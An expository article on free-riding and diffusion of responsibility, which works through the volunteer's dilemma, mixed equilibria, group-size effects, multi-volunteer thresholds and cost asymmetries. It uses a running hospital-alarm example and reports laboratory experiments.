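# Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility in shared tasks

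## What does it mean to free-ride on a shared task?

Free-riding means leaving work to others because one will share the benefit if they do it. It arises when several people want the same job done and any of them could do it, such as reporting a power cut in the neighbourhood, refilling an office coffee pot or answering a bell on a hospital ward. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and philosophers study it, and most use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

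The people who depend on the job suffer only from a service failure, meaning that nobody does the job, or somebody does it too late or worse than one responsible person would have. Plenty of free-riding causes no service failure. If four colleagues out of five leave the washing-up to the fifth, who always does it, the arrangement may be unfair, but the dishes get done. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), Garrett Cullity draws a similar line between free riding proper, where some people live off the contributions of others, and non-production, where nobody contributes and so there is nothing to ride on. Game theorists tend to use the term more loosely, for holding back one's own contribution whether or not others contribute. The looser sense is handier for shared tasks, because people usually have to decide whether to act before they know whether anyone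 else will.

### An alarm that anyone can answer

Suppose an alarm reaches everyone on a shift at the same moment. If anyone answers, everyone on the shift gets a benefit worth 10, and each person who answers loses time worth 2. They all decide at once, without talking or seeing what the others do. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In its general form, one volunteer is enough to give everyone a benefit *b*, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount *c*.

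The people on the shift are the players, and a player's payoff is the benefit that player receives less any cost that player pays. For any one of them the payoffs are these:

| | Nobody else answers | At least one other person answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | 8 | 8 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 10 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If nobody else is going to answer, the best response is to answer, for a payoff of 8 rather than 0. If somebody else is, the best response is to hold back, for a payoff of 10 rather than 8.

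A player is pivotal when their own action decides whether the job gets done. On this shift, that happens only when everybody else holds back. Nobody can know in advance what the others will do, so the choice depends on the odds. Answering yields 8 for certain, while holding back yields, on average, 10 multiplied by the chance that someone else answers. A player does better to answer if they think there is more than a one-in-five chance that nobody else will.

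A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The alarm game has one for every person on the shift, in which that person answers and the others don't. If the person answering stopped, their payoff would fall from 8 to 0, and if anyone else also answered, that person's payoff would fall from 10 to 8. On a shift of five, the payoffs in each of these equilibria total 48, the most the group can get. It is not an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the alarm, because any one person could raise their payoff from 0 to 8 by answering. So entirely selfish people can get the alarm answered without duplicated effort, provided they know whose turn it is.

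Often the five do not know which of them will answer. All are in the same position, each would rather someone else did it, and the rules give them no way to choose who does. That leaves a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions with fixed probabilities. In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player uses the same probabilities. On a shift of two, each answers with probability 0.8. Against a colleague who does that, holding back yields 10 eight times in ten, an average of 8, the same as answering, so neither gains by changing. Two colleagues who play this way will sometimes both answer and sometimes both hold back. Steven Pinker, in a 2025 book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist, likens the situation to poker, with each player trying to read the others while hiding their own intentions.

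The chance that a given person acts is therefore different from the success probability, which is the chance that the group gets the job done. On a larger shift, each person may act less often, but more people can act, so the net effect on the success probability has to be calculated.

The answered alarm is a public good for the shift, since every member benefits whether or not they helped produce it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defines a public good by exclusion: if one member of a group consumes it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. A good is public only with respect to some group. Olson's example is a parade, which people living above the route can watch for free but people in the stands need a ticket to see. Many economists also require that one person's use leave no less for others. Cullity warns against building either condition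 into the idea of free-riding, because people can free-ride on goods that are not public. In a tax-funded hospital, for example, a bed one patient occupies is unavailable to others, and the state could turn non-payers away, yet people can still be tempted to evade the tax.

### Why the alarm is not a prisoner's dilemma

The textbook model of free-riding is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police offer each of two suspects leniency for testifying against the other. In a workplace version, two people share a workshop, and each can spend an hour tidying it. Each hour of tidying raises each person's payoff by 3, but the effort lowers the payoff of the person who does it by 4.

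| | The other does not tidy | The other tidies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy** | −1 | 2 |
| **Do not tidy** | 0 | 3 |

Leaving the mess alone is better by 1 in both columns. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if, like this one, it is best whatever the others do. If both people follow it, they each end with 0, although they could have had 2 each. *Social dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines the whole class of such situations by these two properties. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the rest do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

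The alarm game doesn't meet the first half of that definition, because each person wants to work if nobody else will. Diekmann distinguished the volunteer's dilemma from other social traps by its lack of a dominant strategy. In a review of research on social dilemmas, Van Lange and colleagues (2013) object that the definition by dominance leaves out other situations with the same conflict between private and common interest. Cullity agrees that a free-rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone may have good reason to avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund, and still have good reason to join a neighbourhood watch where there are no police.

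The two tasks need different remedies. In the workshop, putting a name on a rota achieves nothing by itself, because the named person still loses 1 by tidying. Somebody has to change the payoffs, with a wage, a fine, or a colleague who will retaliate next week. On the shift, a name is enough, because a person who knows that nobody else will answer the alarm wants to answer it. Diekmann likewise found a definitive account of rational play only for the version of the game where the players can talk freely beforehand. Selfish players always fail in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but only some of the time in the alarm game. When they succeed, their free-riding affects only who answers the alarm.

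### How separate efforts make one result

The workshop and the alarm also differ in how individual efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules, under which the group gets only the largest single contribution or only the smallest. If three people contribute 5, 3 and 1, the group gets 9 under the sum rule, 5 under the best-shot rule and 1 under the weakest-link rule.

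The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total work of its builders. It may depend on the lowest point, where the attackers will climb. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters. Free-riding takes a different form in each:

- **Sum.** People trim their own work because the work of others can replace it.
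- **Best shot.** Everyone except the person making the best effort can do nothing without any loss to the group, and each hopes to be among the idle.
- **Weakest link.** Nobody can live off the others, since slacking drags the result down for the slacker too, but nobody has a reason to exceed the lowest effort either.

In a 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer worked through the weakest-link case for two people. Each person matches the other's contribution up to a personal maximum. Any equal contributions up to the lower of the two maxima, including zero, are then an equilibrium, so low expectations of each other are a bigger danger than exploitation.

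Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in a public good is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported laboratory results that strongly agreed, though their subjects moved in sequence, which people facing a simultaneous alarm cannot do. The difference between the sum and best-shot rules depends on assumptions about cost. In Varian's model, an extra unit of effort always costs a given person the same, and under both rules the person with the most to gain relative to cost does everything while the others free-ride.

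The alarm is an all-or-nothing version of a best-shot task, the type where Hirshleifer expected the most trouble. Hirshleifer also used the three rules to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, arguing that survival may then depend on each person doing their duty, as a chain depends on every link. An alarm on a shift is a small emergency of the opposite kind, because the group survives as long as one person raises it.

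### Olson's thesis about large groups

The idea that free-riding gets worse in larger groups is much older than game theory. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours could not reach such an agreement, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In the terms above, both neighbours are pivotal in the first case, while hardly anyone is in the second.

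Olson generalised the observation, arguing that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or separately rewards those who contribute. Social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". As a group grows, each member's share of the total benefit shrinks, and so does the reward for acting. It also becomes less likely that any one member, or any small set of members, gains enough to make acting worthwhile even if nobody else contributes. And organising takes more resources with each additional person who has to agree. Elinor Ostrom notes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a label that overstates it because Olson exempted small groups.

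One of Olson's examples of a shared task done badly is a large meeting. Each participant knows that their own preparation will hardly affect the decision, so many arrive unprepared. Olson also cites a study of a large bank in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the secretary explained that the bank deliberately kept committees small when it wanted action.

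Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, and presumed that such a group would get it. In the alarm example, everyone on the shift gains 10 for a cost of 2, so the shift is privileged at any size. Olson discussed this case in two footnotes and treated it as unimportant. In one, he conceded that each member might hold back, wrongly believing that another would act, but doubted that they would all keep making that mistake permanently. In the other, he called the case of a large group with a good that takes so little to provide "surely empirically trivial", and added that the group would in any case get far too little of the good, because the right amount grows with the membership.

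Neither point resolves the alarm example. People may have only a few minutes to respond to an alarm, which is too little time to correct a mistake. In the mixed equilibrium, holding back isn't a mistake anyway, because it has the same expected payoff as answering. The right number of answers also doesn't grow with the group, since one is enough for five people or five hundred.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road, which every passing driver could report and every driver may assume another has reported. They also point to large groups that succeed. About 9.2 million people a year give blood in the United States, and more than 12,000 programmers have written code for the Linux operating system without pay. Part of their explanation is that some people want to do the good deed themselves, even when others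 would do it. The payoffs of 10 and 2 leave out that motive, which limits how well they predict what real people do.

### Why nobody came

An unanswered alarm looks the same from outside whatever caused it, and writers on the subject often run three causes together.

Free-riding is a matter of incentive. A worker hears an alarm, knows what it means, and holds back because a colleague will probably go. Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological claim that a person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. A worker who feels this way may never consider whether going is worth the effort, and might go without a thought if alone in the building. A worker may also not know that the job needs doing, because they did not hear the alarm, took it for a test, or believed that somebody had already dealt with it. Cullity separates failures that come from missing information from failures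 that come from conflicting interests, and this kind of ignorance belongs in the first group.

It is easy to confuse shirking with misjudging whether help is needed. Pinker describes the classic hypothesis about bystanders as the idea that everyone assumes someone else will step in, and that if nobody does, the situation can't be very serious. The first assumption is about who will act, and the second is about whether there is an emergency. A bystander who doesn't help because of the second assumption is mistaken but isn't shirking.

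Writers also disagree about how free-riding and diffusion of responsibility are related. Diekmann wrote that diffusion often produces the outcome in which everybody loses. Pinker considers diffusion a nebulous metaphor and the volunteer's dilemma game a deeper explanation. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, by Pinker and colleagues, tries to separate the two by examining what people know about each other's knowledge.

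In Pinker's example, a block of flats needs one tenant to change the furnace filter. If the landlord posts a notice, every tenant can hope that another will do it. Suppose instead that the landlord tells the tenants one at a time, and that one of them, unseen, overhears the landlord telling a neighbour. The eavesdropper can leave the job to the neighbour, who has no reason to think that anybody else knows. The same number of people could do the job in both cases, but the eavesdropper has a much stronger incentive to leave it alone than a tenant who read the notice, so reluctance doesn't come only from the number of people.

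Remedies are less useful for telling the causes apart. A louder bell helps a worker who did not hear the first one, but not a worker who heard it and is waiting for a colleague to respond. Naming one person per shift, however, both removes the uncertainty about who will respond and makes that person solely responsible, so a rota that works is not evidence for free-riding over diffusion, or the reverse.

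## How can a group that wants a job done end with nobody doing it?

Without a rota, an alarm can go unanswered even when all five people on shift want someone to answer it. There are five equilibria in which exactly one person answers, but in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) writes that players usually cannot reach such equilibria without coordination.

Suppose that Ann, one of the five, looks for a reason why she in particular should answer the alarm. Everyone has the same payoffs, and nobody sits nearer the bell or has a job title that singles them out. Her four colleagues can therefore find any reason she finds, and if they all act on it, five people get up. If they all act on a reason to leave the alarm to a colleague, nobody gets up. To settle on one person, the group needs to talk, or to have a shared history or some visible difference between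 its members. Even talking may take a while, because each person gets 8 in the equilibrium where they answer and 10 in each of the other four.

Some game theorists formally require that renumbering the players not change the solution. An equilibrium in which only player 3 answers breaks this rule, because renumbering would change who has to answer. Diekmann points out that only the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the alarm game meets the requirement, so theories that impose it, such as that of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, select that equilibrium.

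The requirement suits strangers, and shifts whose membership changes too fast for habits to form. Colleagues who hear the same alarm every week can remember who went last time. *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) models players who keep revising their choices, usually but not always towards the better reply. Play can move between equilibria in which one player volunteers, and in the long run it favours some of them over others, so habit can take the place of a rota. The habitual volunteer need not be the person who finds the job least burdensome.

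### Deriving the mixed equilibrium

Suppose *n* people are on the shift and each independently answers with probability *p*. Anyone who answers gets *b* − *c* for certain. Anyone who holds back gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people answers, and nothing otherwise. The chance that all the others hold back is (1 − p)^(n − 1).

A person will mix the two actions only if both pay the same on average, because otherwise they would always take the better one. So *p* has to satisfy

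b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)].

Rearranging gives

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = c/b, and therefore p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

The left-hand side of the rearranged equation is the chance that nobody else answers, so that a given person's choice decides whether the job gets done. In equilibrium, this chance must equal the ratio of cost to benefit. For the alarm, that ratio is one in five, the same threshold as before.

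The alarm goes unanswered when all *n* people hold back, which happens with probability

(1 − p)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

For the standing example, where *c*/*b* is 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| People on the shift | Chance that each answers | Chance that nobody answers | Average number who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
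| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

### Why more people make failure likelier

Each person answers less often on a larger shift, as one would expect. The rise in failures is more surprising, since a hundred people have far more chances to act than two. It follows from the pivot condition, which keeps the chance that nobody *else* answers at 0.2 whatever the size of the shift. The alarm goes unanswered only if the remaining person also holds back. On a shift of two, that person holds back a fifth of the time, so the failure rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. On a shift of 100, that person holds back 98 per cent of the time, so the failure rate is almost 0.2. Adding colleagues doesn't make the shift safer, because everyone responds by answering less often.

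The failure rate therefore climbs towards *c*/*b* as the group grows, but never passes it. In *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, the biologist Marco Archetti (2009) gives figures for the case where acting costs 0.3 of the damage that failure does. Nobody acts 9 per cent of the time in a group of 2, 26 per cent in a group of 10 and 29 per cent in a group of 50. Most of the increase comes with the first few extra members, and going from ten people to a thousand adds little.

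The ceiling also limits what the model can explain. If the effort of doing a job is worth a hundredth of each member's benefit from it, a group of any size should leave it undone at most one time in a hundred. Selfish play in this equilibrium cannot explain why a large group would regularly neglect such a job, though it can explain why nobody reports a broken traffic signal if each driver's own gain from the repair is only a little larger than the bother of a phone call.

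As *n* grows, the average number of people who answer an alarm approaches the natural logarithm of *b*/*c*, which is 1.61 here. On average, that is more than enough effort to deal with every alarm, but it is badly spread. On a shift of 100, about 20 per cent of alarms are answered by nobody, 32 per cent by exactly one person, and 48 per cent by two or more.

### What the members lose, and what everyone else loses

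Both actions have the same expected payoff in equilibrium, so every member expects *b* − *c*, or 8, the same as they would get by answering the alarm alone. The five together expect 40, compared with 48 if one named person answered. Unanswered alarms account for about 6.7 of the difference, and unnecessary trips for about 1.3.

Without a rota, each member of staff expects a payoff of 8, whether the shift has five people or 100. A fair rota would raise the average to 9.6 on a shift of five and 9.98 on a shift of 100, where each person would answer only one alarm in 100. But even without a rota, extra colleagues leave staff no worse off, so they have no complaint that would lead them to fix the problem. Patients have reason to complain, because the chance that nobody answers the bell rises from 4 per cent with two staff to nearly 20 per cent with a hundred.

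Anyone who answers the alarm gets 8, whatever their colleagues do. When Diekmann introduced the game in 1985, he saw this as a weakness of the mixed equilibrium, because players who risk an unanswered alarm expect no more than 8 either. In 1977 Harsanyi had proposed a theory of rational play under which players should take the amount they can guarantee themselves if an equilibrium offers no more. Under that theory everyone answers, so the alarm never goes unanswered, but each player in a shift of five still gets only 8 because four of the trips are wasted. The objection is that anyone who was sure a colleague would answer could stay put and get 10. The prediction of failure therefore depends on requiring that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Diekmann also notes that people in experiments volunteer more often than the mixed equilibrium implies.

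Five people who must decide separately could do much better than the equilibrium, so lack of coordination alone does not explain the failures. Suppose they all had to use the same probability and chose whichever was best for the group. That probability comes from replacing *c*/*b* in the formula for *p* with *c*/(*nb*), since an answer now counts as a benefit to all *n* people. Each would answer with probability 0.55 instead of 0.33, the alarm would go unanswered less than 2 per cent of the time, and each would expect about 8.7. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrational". Diekmann considered it as a solution but found that it is not an equilibrium. If Ann's four colleagues answer with probability 0.55, they all hold back only 4 per cent of the time. Ann therefore expects 9.6 by staying in her chair and 8 by getting up, and each of her colleagues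 has the same reason to stay seated.

Players who care about each other have less reason to stay put. Archetti analyses groups of relatives, in which each animal counts a fraction *r* of its companions' gains as its own, where *r* is their genetic relatedness. The pivot condition becomes

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = (c/b) / [1 + r(n − 1)].

The same algebra applies when people care somewhat about their colleagues. If each person on the shift values a colleague's benefit at a tenth of their own, the chance that nobody answers is 3 per cent with two people, 9 per cent with six, 8 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with a hundred. Once a group is large enough, even slight concern for others makes an answer more likely as the group grows, because one answer helps so many people. When *r*, the weight on a colleague's benefit, is 1, the formula gives the superrational probability, which is now an equilibrium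 because Ann cares as much about her colleagues' payoffs as about her own.

### What it means to mix

People on a shift do not decide at random whether to answer a bell. The mixed equilibrium also poses a logical puzzle, because if answering and holding back leave Ann equally well off, she has no reason to answer with probability 0.33 rather than 0.1 or 0.9.

Her colleagues' incentives, not her own, determine the 0.33 probability that Ann answers. If they all expected their fellow workers to answer more often than that, each would do better to hold back, and if they expected less, each would do better to answer. So 0.33 is the only expectation they can all share without it leading them to act in ways that contradict it. It makes sense to read it as a measure of what the others believe about Ann rather than of how she decides.

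In 1973 Harsanyi showed where such beliefs could come from, in an argument known as purification. Suppose Ann and Ben share a shift, and the cost of answering varies a little from day to day, because sometimes they are in the middle of a phone call and sometimes they are already on their feet. Each person's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and only that person knows today's figure. Each can then follow the rule of answering whenever today's cost is below 2.5, which happens three days in four. When Ann's cost is exactly 2.5, answering gives her 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and relying on Ben gives her an average of 10 × 0.75, also 7.5. At any lower cost she prefers to answer, and at any higher cost she prefers to hold back. Each is therefore unsure what the other will do, even though neither acts at random.

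If the costs vary less, between 1.9 and 2.1, the cut-off is about 2.06 and Ann and Ben each answer 79 per cent of the time. As the variation shrinks to nothing, this approaches the mixed equilibrium's 80 per cent. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a good approximation of how people behave when their costs vary slightly for reasons their colleagues can't see. Nobody answers on days when Ann and Ben are both busy and each reasonably expects the other to be free.

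Archetti offers another reading, which fits animals and microbes better. Each individual may always behave the same way, as long as the population contains the right mixture of types. If 80 per cent of a workforce always answered, 20 per cent never did, and a manager drew pairs at random, 4 per cent of pairs would contain nobody who answered. In Archetti's examples, yeast cells release an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell, and viruses that infect the same cell share the replication enzymes that some of them produce. Both populations can contain producers and free-riders.

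Purification works when private differences are small, but large ones can change the results. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) cite an example in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*: Justin Johnson's model of open-source software, in which programmers have private information about both their costs and benefits. In that model, a larger group may be more or less likely to get the job done, but its members' expected payoffs rise with its size.

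### Raising the price of failure

In the formula for an unanswered alarm, the failure rate falls as the benefit *b* rises. Archetti concludes from this that making failure more harmful makes it less likely. If the benefit on a shift of five rises from 10 to 20 while the cost stays at 2, the chance that nobody answers drops from 13 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Archetti calls the strategy brinkmanship, a word borrowed from Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence, and gives the example of neighbours who dump waste that any one of them could clear up. If one of them makes their own waste more toxic, and everybody knows it, somebody is more likely to clean up. The added danger leaves the players no worse off on average. Each member of the shift expects to lose 2 from missed alarms and effort together, compared with having the job done for free, whether the damage from a missed alarm is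 10 or 20.

The staff gain nothing either, and in a large group the total harm from missed alarms hardly falls. On a shift of 100, doubling the damage from a missed alarm halves the failure rate, from 19.7 to 9.8 per cent, so the average harm per person only moves from 1.97 to 1.95. Increasing the damage also fails if the extra damage falls on somebody who cannot do the job. When a missed alarm becomes more dangerous for the patient but no worse for the staff, the staff's payoffs don't change, and neither does the chance that nobody comes.

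### Jobs that need more than one volunteer

Now suppose that the alarm calls staff to lift a patient, which takes two people. Each person who turns up still loses 2, and everyone gets 10 if at least two come. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed games like this, in which a group gets a public good if at least *k* people contribute. As with the single alarm, there are equilibria in which exactly the right number of people act. Here, any two of the five go and the other three stay.

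When two people are needed, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody goes, which the single alarm does not have. If Ann expects no one else to turn up, she would lose 2 by going and still be unable to lift the patient, so she is right to stay, and so are the others. A group that needs two or more volunteers can therefore fail every time, rather than occasionally through bad luck as when one is enough, and no member can improve the outcome alone.

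Ann's action now matters only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others act, and in a mixed equilibrium the chance of that must equal *c*/*b*. For the lift on a shift of five, two probabilities of going satisfy this condition, about 0.06 and 0.55. If everyone's probability of going lies between them, going is better than staying, so more people will start to go. If it lies below 0.06, staying is better, and the group moves towards nobody going. So 0.06 is a tipping point, and the group returns to the equilibrium at 0.55 after small disturbances.

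Nöldeke and Peña study the better of the two equilibria, partly because it is the stable one and partly because it shows the most that identical people can achieve without assigning roles. For the two-person lift it gives:

| People on the shift | Chance that each goes | Chance that the lift fails | Payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 7.4 |
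| 100 | 0.026 | 0.27 | 7.2 |

Nöldeke and Peña prove that the same pattern holds when a job needs any fixed number of volunteers above one. As the group grows, each person is less likely to act and the group is less likely to succeed. The payoff per person also falls, whereas it stays constant when one volunteer is enough. They take this as confirmation of Olson's claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. The one-volunteer case supports only half of that claim, since the job gets done less often but the members are no worse off.

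In large groups, the expected number of volunteers rises with group size if the cost of volunteering is low enough relative to the benefit, and falls otherwise. For a job that needs two people, the threshold is a cost of about 11 per cent of the benefit. Below that, a larger group has more volunteers on average but fails more often.

A group can become too large to get a job done. If a job needs six people, and acting costs each of them a fifth of the benefit, the mixed equilibria exist only in groups of up to 22. In a group of 23, no probability of acting gives each person a one-in-five chance of being the decisive sixth volunteer, so the only symmetric equilibrium left is for nobody to act. Palfrey and Rosenthal had written that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups, and Nöldeke and Peña make this more exact. Each person's probability of acting shrinks towards zero as the group grows,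 but if the cost is low enough, the group's probability of success does not. For the two-person lift, it settles at about 72 per cent. If the number needed grows in proportion to the group, however, a large enough group always loses the mixed equilibria.

Archetti adds that in a group of 20, the job is most likely to fail when it needs an intermediate number of volunteers. A volunteer's effort is wasted if too few others turn up, or if enough others have already come. The first is rare when the job needs very few people, and the second is rare when it needs nearly everyone. In between, both are common, and both discourage people from going.

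Wasted contributions matter less if the group can return them. Palfrey and Rosenthal also consider a version in which contributors get their money back when the threshold isn't met. Each mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which more people contribute on average. That helps a club collecting deposits for a boat, but not when the contribution is effort, such as a nurse's walk down the corridor. Refunds don't remove the effect of group size either. Nöldeke and Peña find that, when contribution costs are low enough for the mixed equilibria to survive in groups of any size, success still becomes less likely as the group grows.

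All these results hold the number of volunteers needed fixed while the group grows. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, instead fix the number of people who may safely shirk. In one example, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored the security rules. As the organisation grows, the proportion of employees who follow the rules rises towards 100 per cent, because each further lapse is still as dangerous as before. The probability of avoiding an attack may rise or fall, depending on how burdensome the rules are, but the expected payoff always falls. If the organisation can survive two lapses and the burden of following the rules equals a fifth of the benefit to each employee, a very large organisation has only about one lapse on average. About 10 per cent of the time, however, there are three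 or more and the hacker attacks. This equilibrium is also fragile. If employees in a firm of a thousand come to expect more than about three lapses among their colleagues, following the rules is no longer worthwhile, and compliance falls until nobody follows them.

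## What changes when some agents find the job cheaper than others?

When answering an alarm takes the same effort from everyone on the shift, nothing singles out one person to do it. On most real shifts, though, one nurse can answer more easily because they sit beside the call panel, know the patient, or have no paperwork open. Suppose Ann and Ben share a shift, and an answered alarm is worth 10 to each of them. The effort of answering subtracts 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben, and both know all this. Most people would expect Ann to go.

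### Why the mixed equilibrium sends the wrong person

In the mixed equilibrium, by contrast, Ben answers more often than Ann, even though he finds the job four times as costly. Ann gets 9 by answering, so she will mix only if holding back also brings her 9 on average, which means that Ben must answer with probability 0.9. Ben gets 6 by answering, so Ann must answer with probability 0.6.

Each person's probability of answering depends on the other's cost. If Ann's cost were 4, the same as Ben's, both would answer with probability 0.6. If her desk were then moved next to the panel, lowering her cost to 1, she would still answer with probability 0.6, but Ben would answer with probability 0.9. The chance that nobody answers would fall from 16 to 4 per cent, entirely because Ben answers more often, even though his own cost hasn't changed.

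For *n* people, write c_i for person *i*'s cost and q_i for the chance that person *i* holds back. Person *i* is indifferent when the chance that all the others hold back equals c_i/b. Multiplying that chance by q_i gives *Q*, the chance that nobody at all answers, so

Q = q_i × c_i/b, and therefore q_i = Q × b/c_i.

*Q* is the same for everybody, so someone with half the cost is twice as likely to hold back. Multiplying the *n* conditions together gives the failure rate itself:

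Q = [(c_1/b) × (c_2/b) × … × (c_n/b)]^(1/(n − 1)).

With equal costs, this is the failure rate of the ordinary alarm game. If people differ in how much they benefit, the ratio uses each person's own *b*, and the person with the most to gain is the least likely to act.

Diekmann called this result paradoxical and illustrated it with three bystanders who see someone drowning in a lake. Only one of them can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the two non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. Similarly, in a cartel, the firm that could punish a price-cutter most cheaply is the least likely to do so.

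In groups of three or more, an equilibrium in which everyone mixes may not exist. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Ben, and her cost is 4, like Ben's. For Ann to be indifferent, the probability that Ben and Carol both hold back must be 0.1, so each must hold back with probability 0.32. For Ben to be indifferent, the probability that Ann and Carol both hold back must be 0.4. But since Carol holds back with probability 0.32, Ann would have to hold back with a probability above 1, which is impossible. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked out exactly when such an equilibrium exists. It always does in pairs, but not in larger groups if the costs differ too much.

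### The cheapest person as the natural choice

Ann and Ben also have two equilibria without mixing, one in which Ann always answers and one in which Ben always does. Their payoffs total 19 if Ann answers, 16 if Ben does and 15 if they mix. Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot talk often coordinate on whatever stands out to all of them. Here the difference in cost stands out, which gives Ann a reason to answer that she lacked when all her colleagues had the same cost.

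Harsanyi and Selten's theory reaches the same answer by a test called risk dominance, which compares what people would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. In the equilibrium where Ann does the job, she would lose 9 by staying put and Ben would lose 4 by getting up needlessly, which gives a product of 36. In the one where Ben does it, he would lose 6 by staying put and Ann would lose 1 by getting up needlessly, which gives a product of 6. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one to expect. Ann should answer unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that Ben will, while Ben can stay put once he is 60 per cent sure that Ann will.

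Diekmann credits Selten with sketching a proof for groups with one low-cost member and several others with equal, higher costs. Kawagoe and colleagues extended the result to groups with any number of each. But if several members have the same low cost, the test does not distinguish between them, and they face the original dilemma among themselves.

Evolutionary models disagree about who ends up doing the job. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, describe the outcome in which the strongest member does the job as evolutionarily stable and the mixed equilibrium as unstable. He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, dispute that only strong players can provide the good, and in their model the strong player holds back more than the weak ones. Stability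 is a weak guide here anyway, because if Ben always answers and Ann never does, neither gains by changing in that case either.

If Ann does become the regular volunteer, every alarm is answered, but she gets 9 and Ben gets 10. She ends up worse off than Ben because she is better placed to help. Diekmann describes the strong players in this equilibrium as "exploited by their weak co-players".

### What people did when costs were public

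Diekmann tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim. Each made a single choice in a game with a benefit of 100 points, worth about six US dollars, and knew everyone's costs. In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, Healy and Pate (2018) had 144 American undergraduates play 24 rounds, with new partners each time, for a benefit of one dollar. Kawagoe and colleagues ran one-off games with real groups at Chuo University in Japan. The table below gives costs as a percentage of the benefit, which was the same for both members of each pair.

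| Study | Costs | Cheaper member volunteers: mixed equilibrium | Observed | Costlier member volunteers: mixed equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diekmann | 40 and 50 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Diekmann | 20 and 80 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 7% |
| Diekmann | 10 and 50 | 50% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Healy and Pate | 20 and 60 | 40% | 92% | 80% | 16% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues | 33 and 67 | 33% | 87% | 67% | 13% |

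In every pair, the member with the lower cost volunteered more, and the difference grew with the cost gap. Healy and Pate's students also responded to their partner's cost in the opposite direction from the mixed equilibrium. When a low-cost player's partner had a high cost instead of a low one, the low-cost player's equilibrium rate of volunteering fell from 80 to 40 per cent, but the observed rate rose from 51 to 92 per cent.

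The mixed equilibrium is better at predicting how often the job goes undone. Multiplying the two refusal rates in each of Diekmann's pairs gives an 18, 15 and 4 per cent chance that both members hold back, against 20, 16 and 5 per cent in equilibrium. The match may be a coincidence, and in the other two studies the pairs failed less often than in equilibrium. But none of them got the job done every time, as they would have if the member with the lower cost had always acted.

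The evidence from larger groups is more mixed. In Diekmann's groups of five, one member had a cost of 40 and four had a cost of 50. The low-cost member volunteered 30 per cent of the time and the others 56 per cent. Diekmann suspected that the 56 per cent was a fluke, because earlier experiments had never found so much volunteering in groups of that size. In Healy and Pate's groups of six, the three low-cost members volunteered 53 per cent of the time and the three high-cost members 7 per cent. This is close to an equilibrium in which the low-cost members each volunteer with probability 0.55 and the high-cost members never volunteer.

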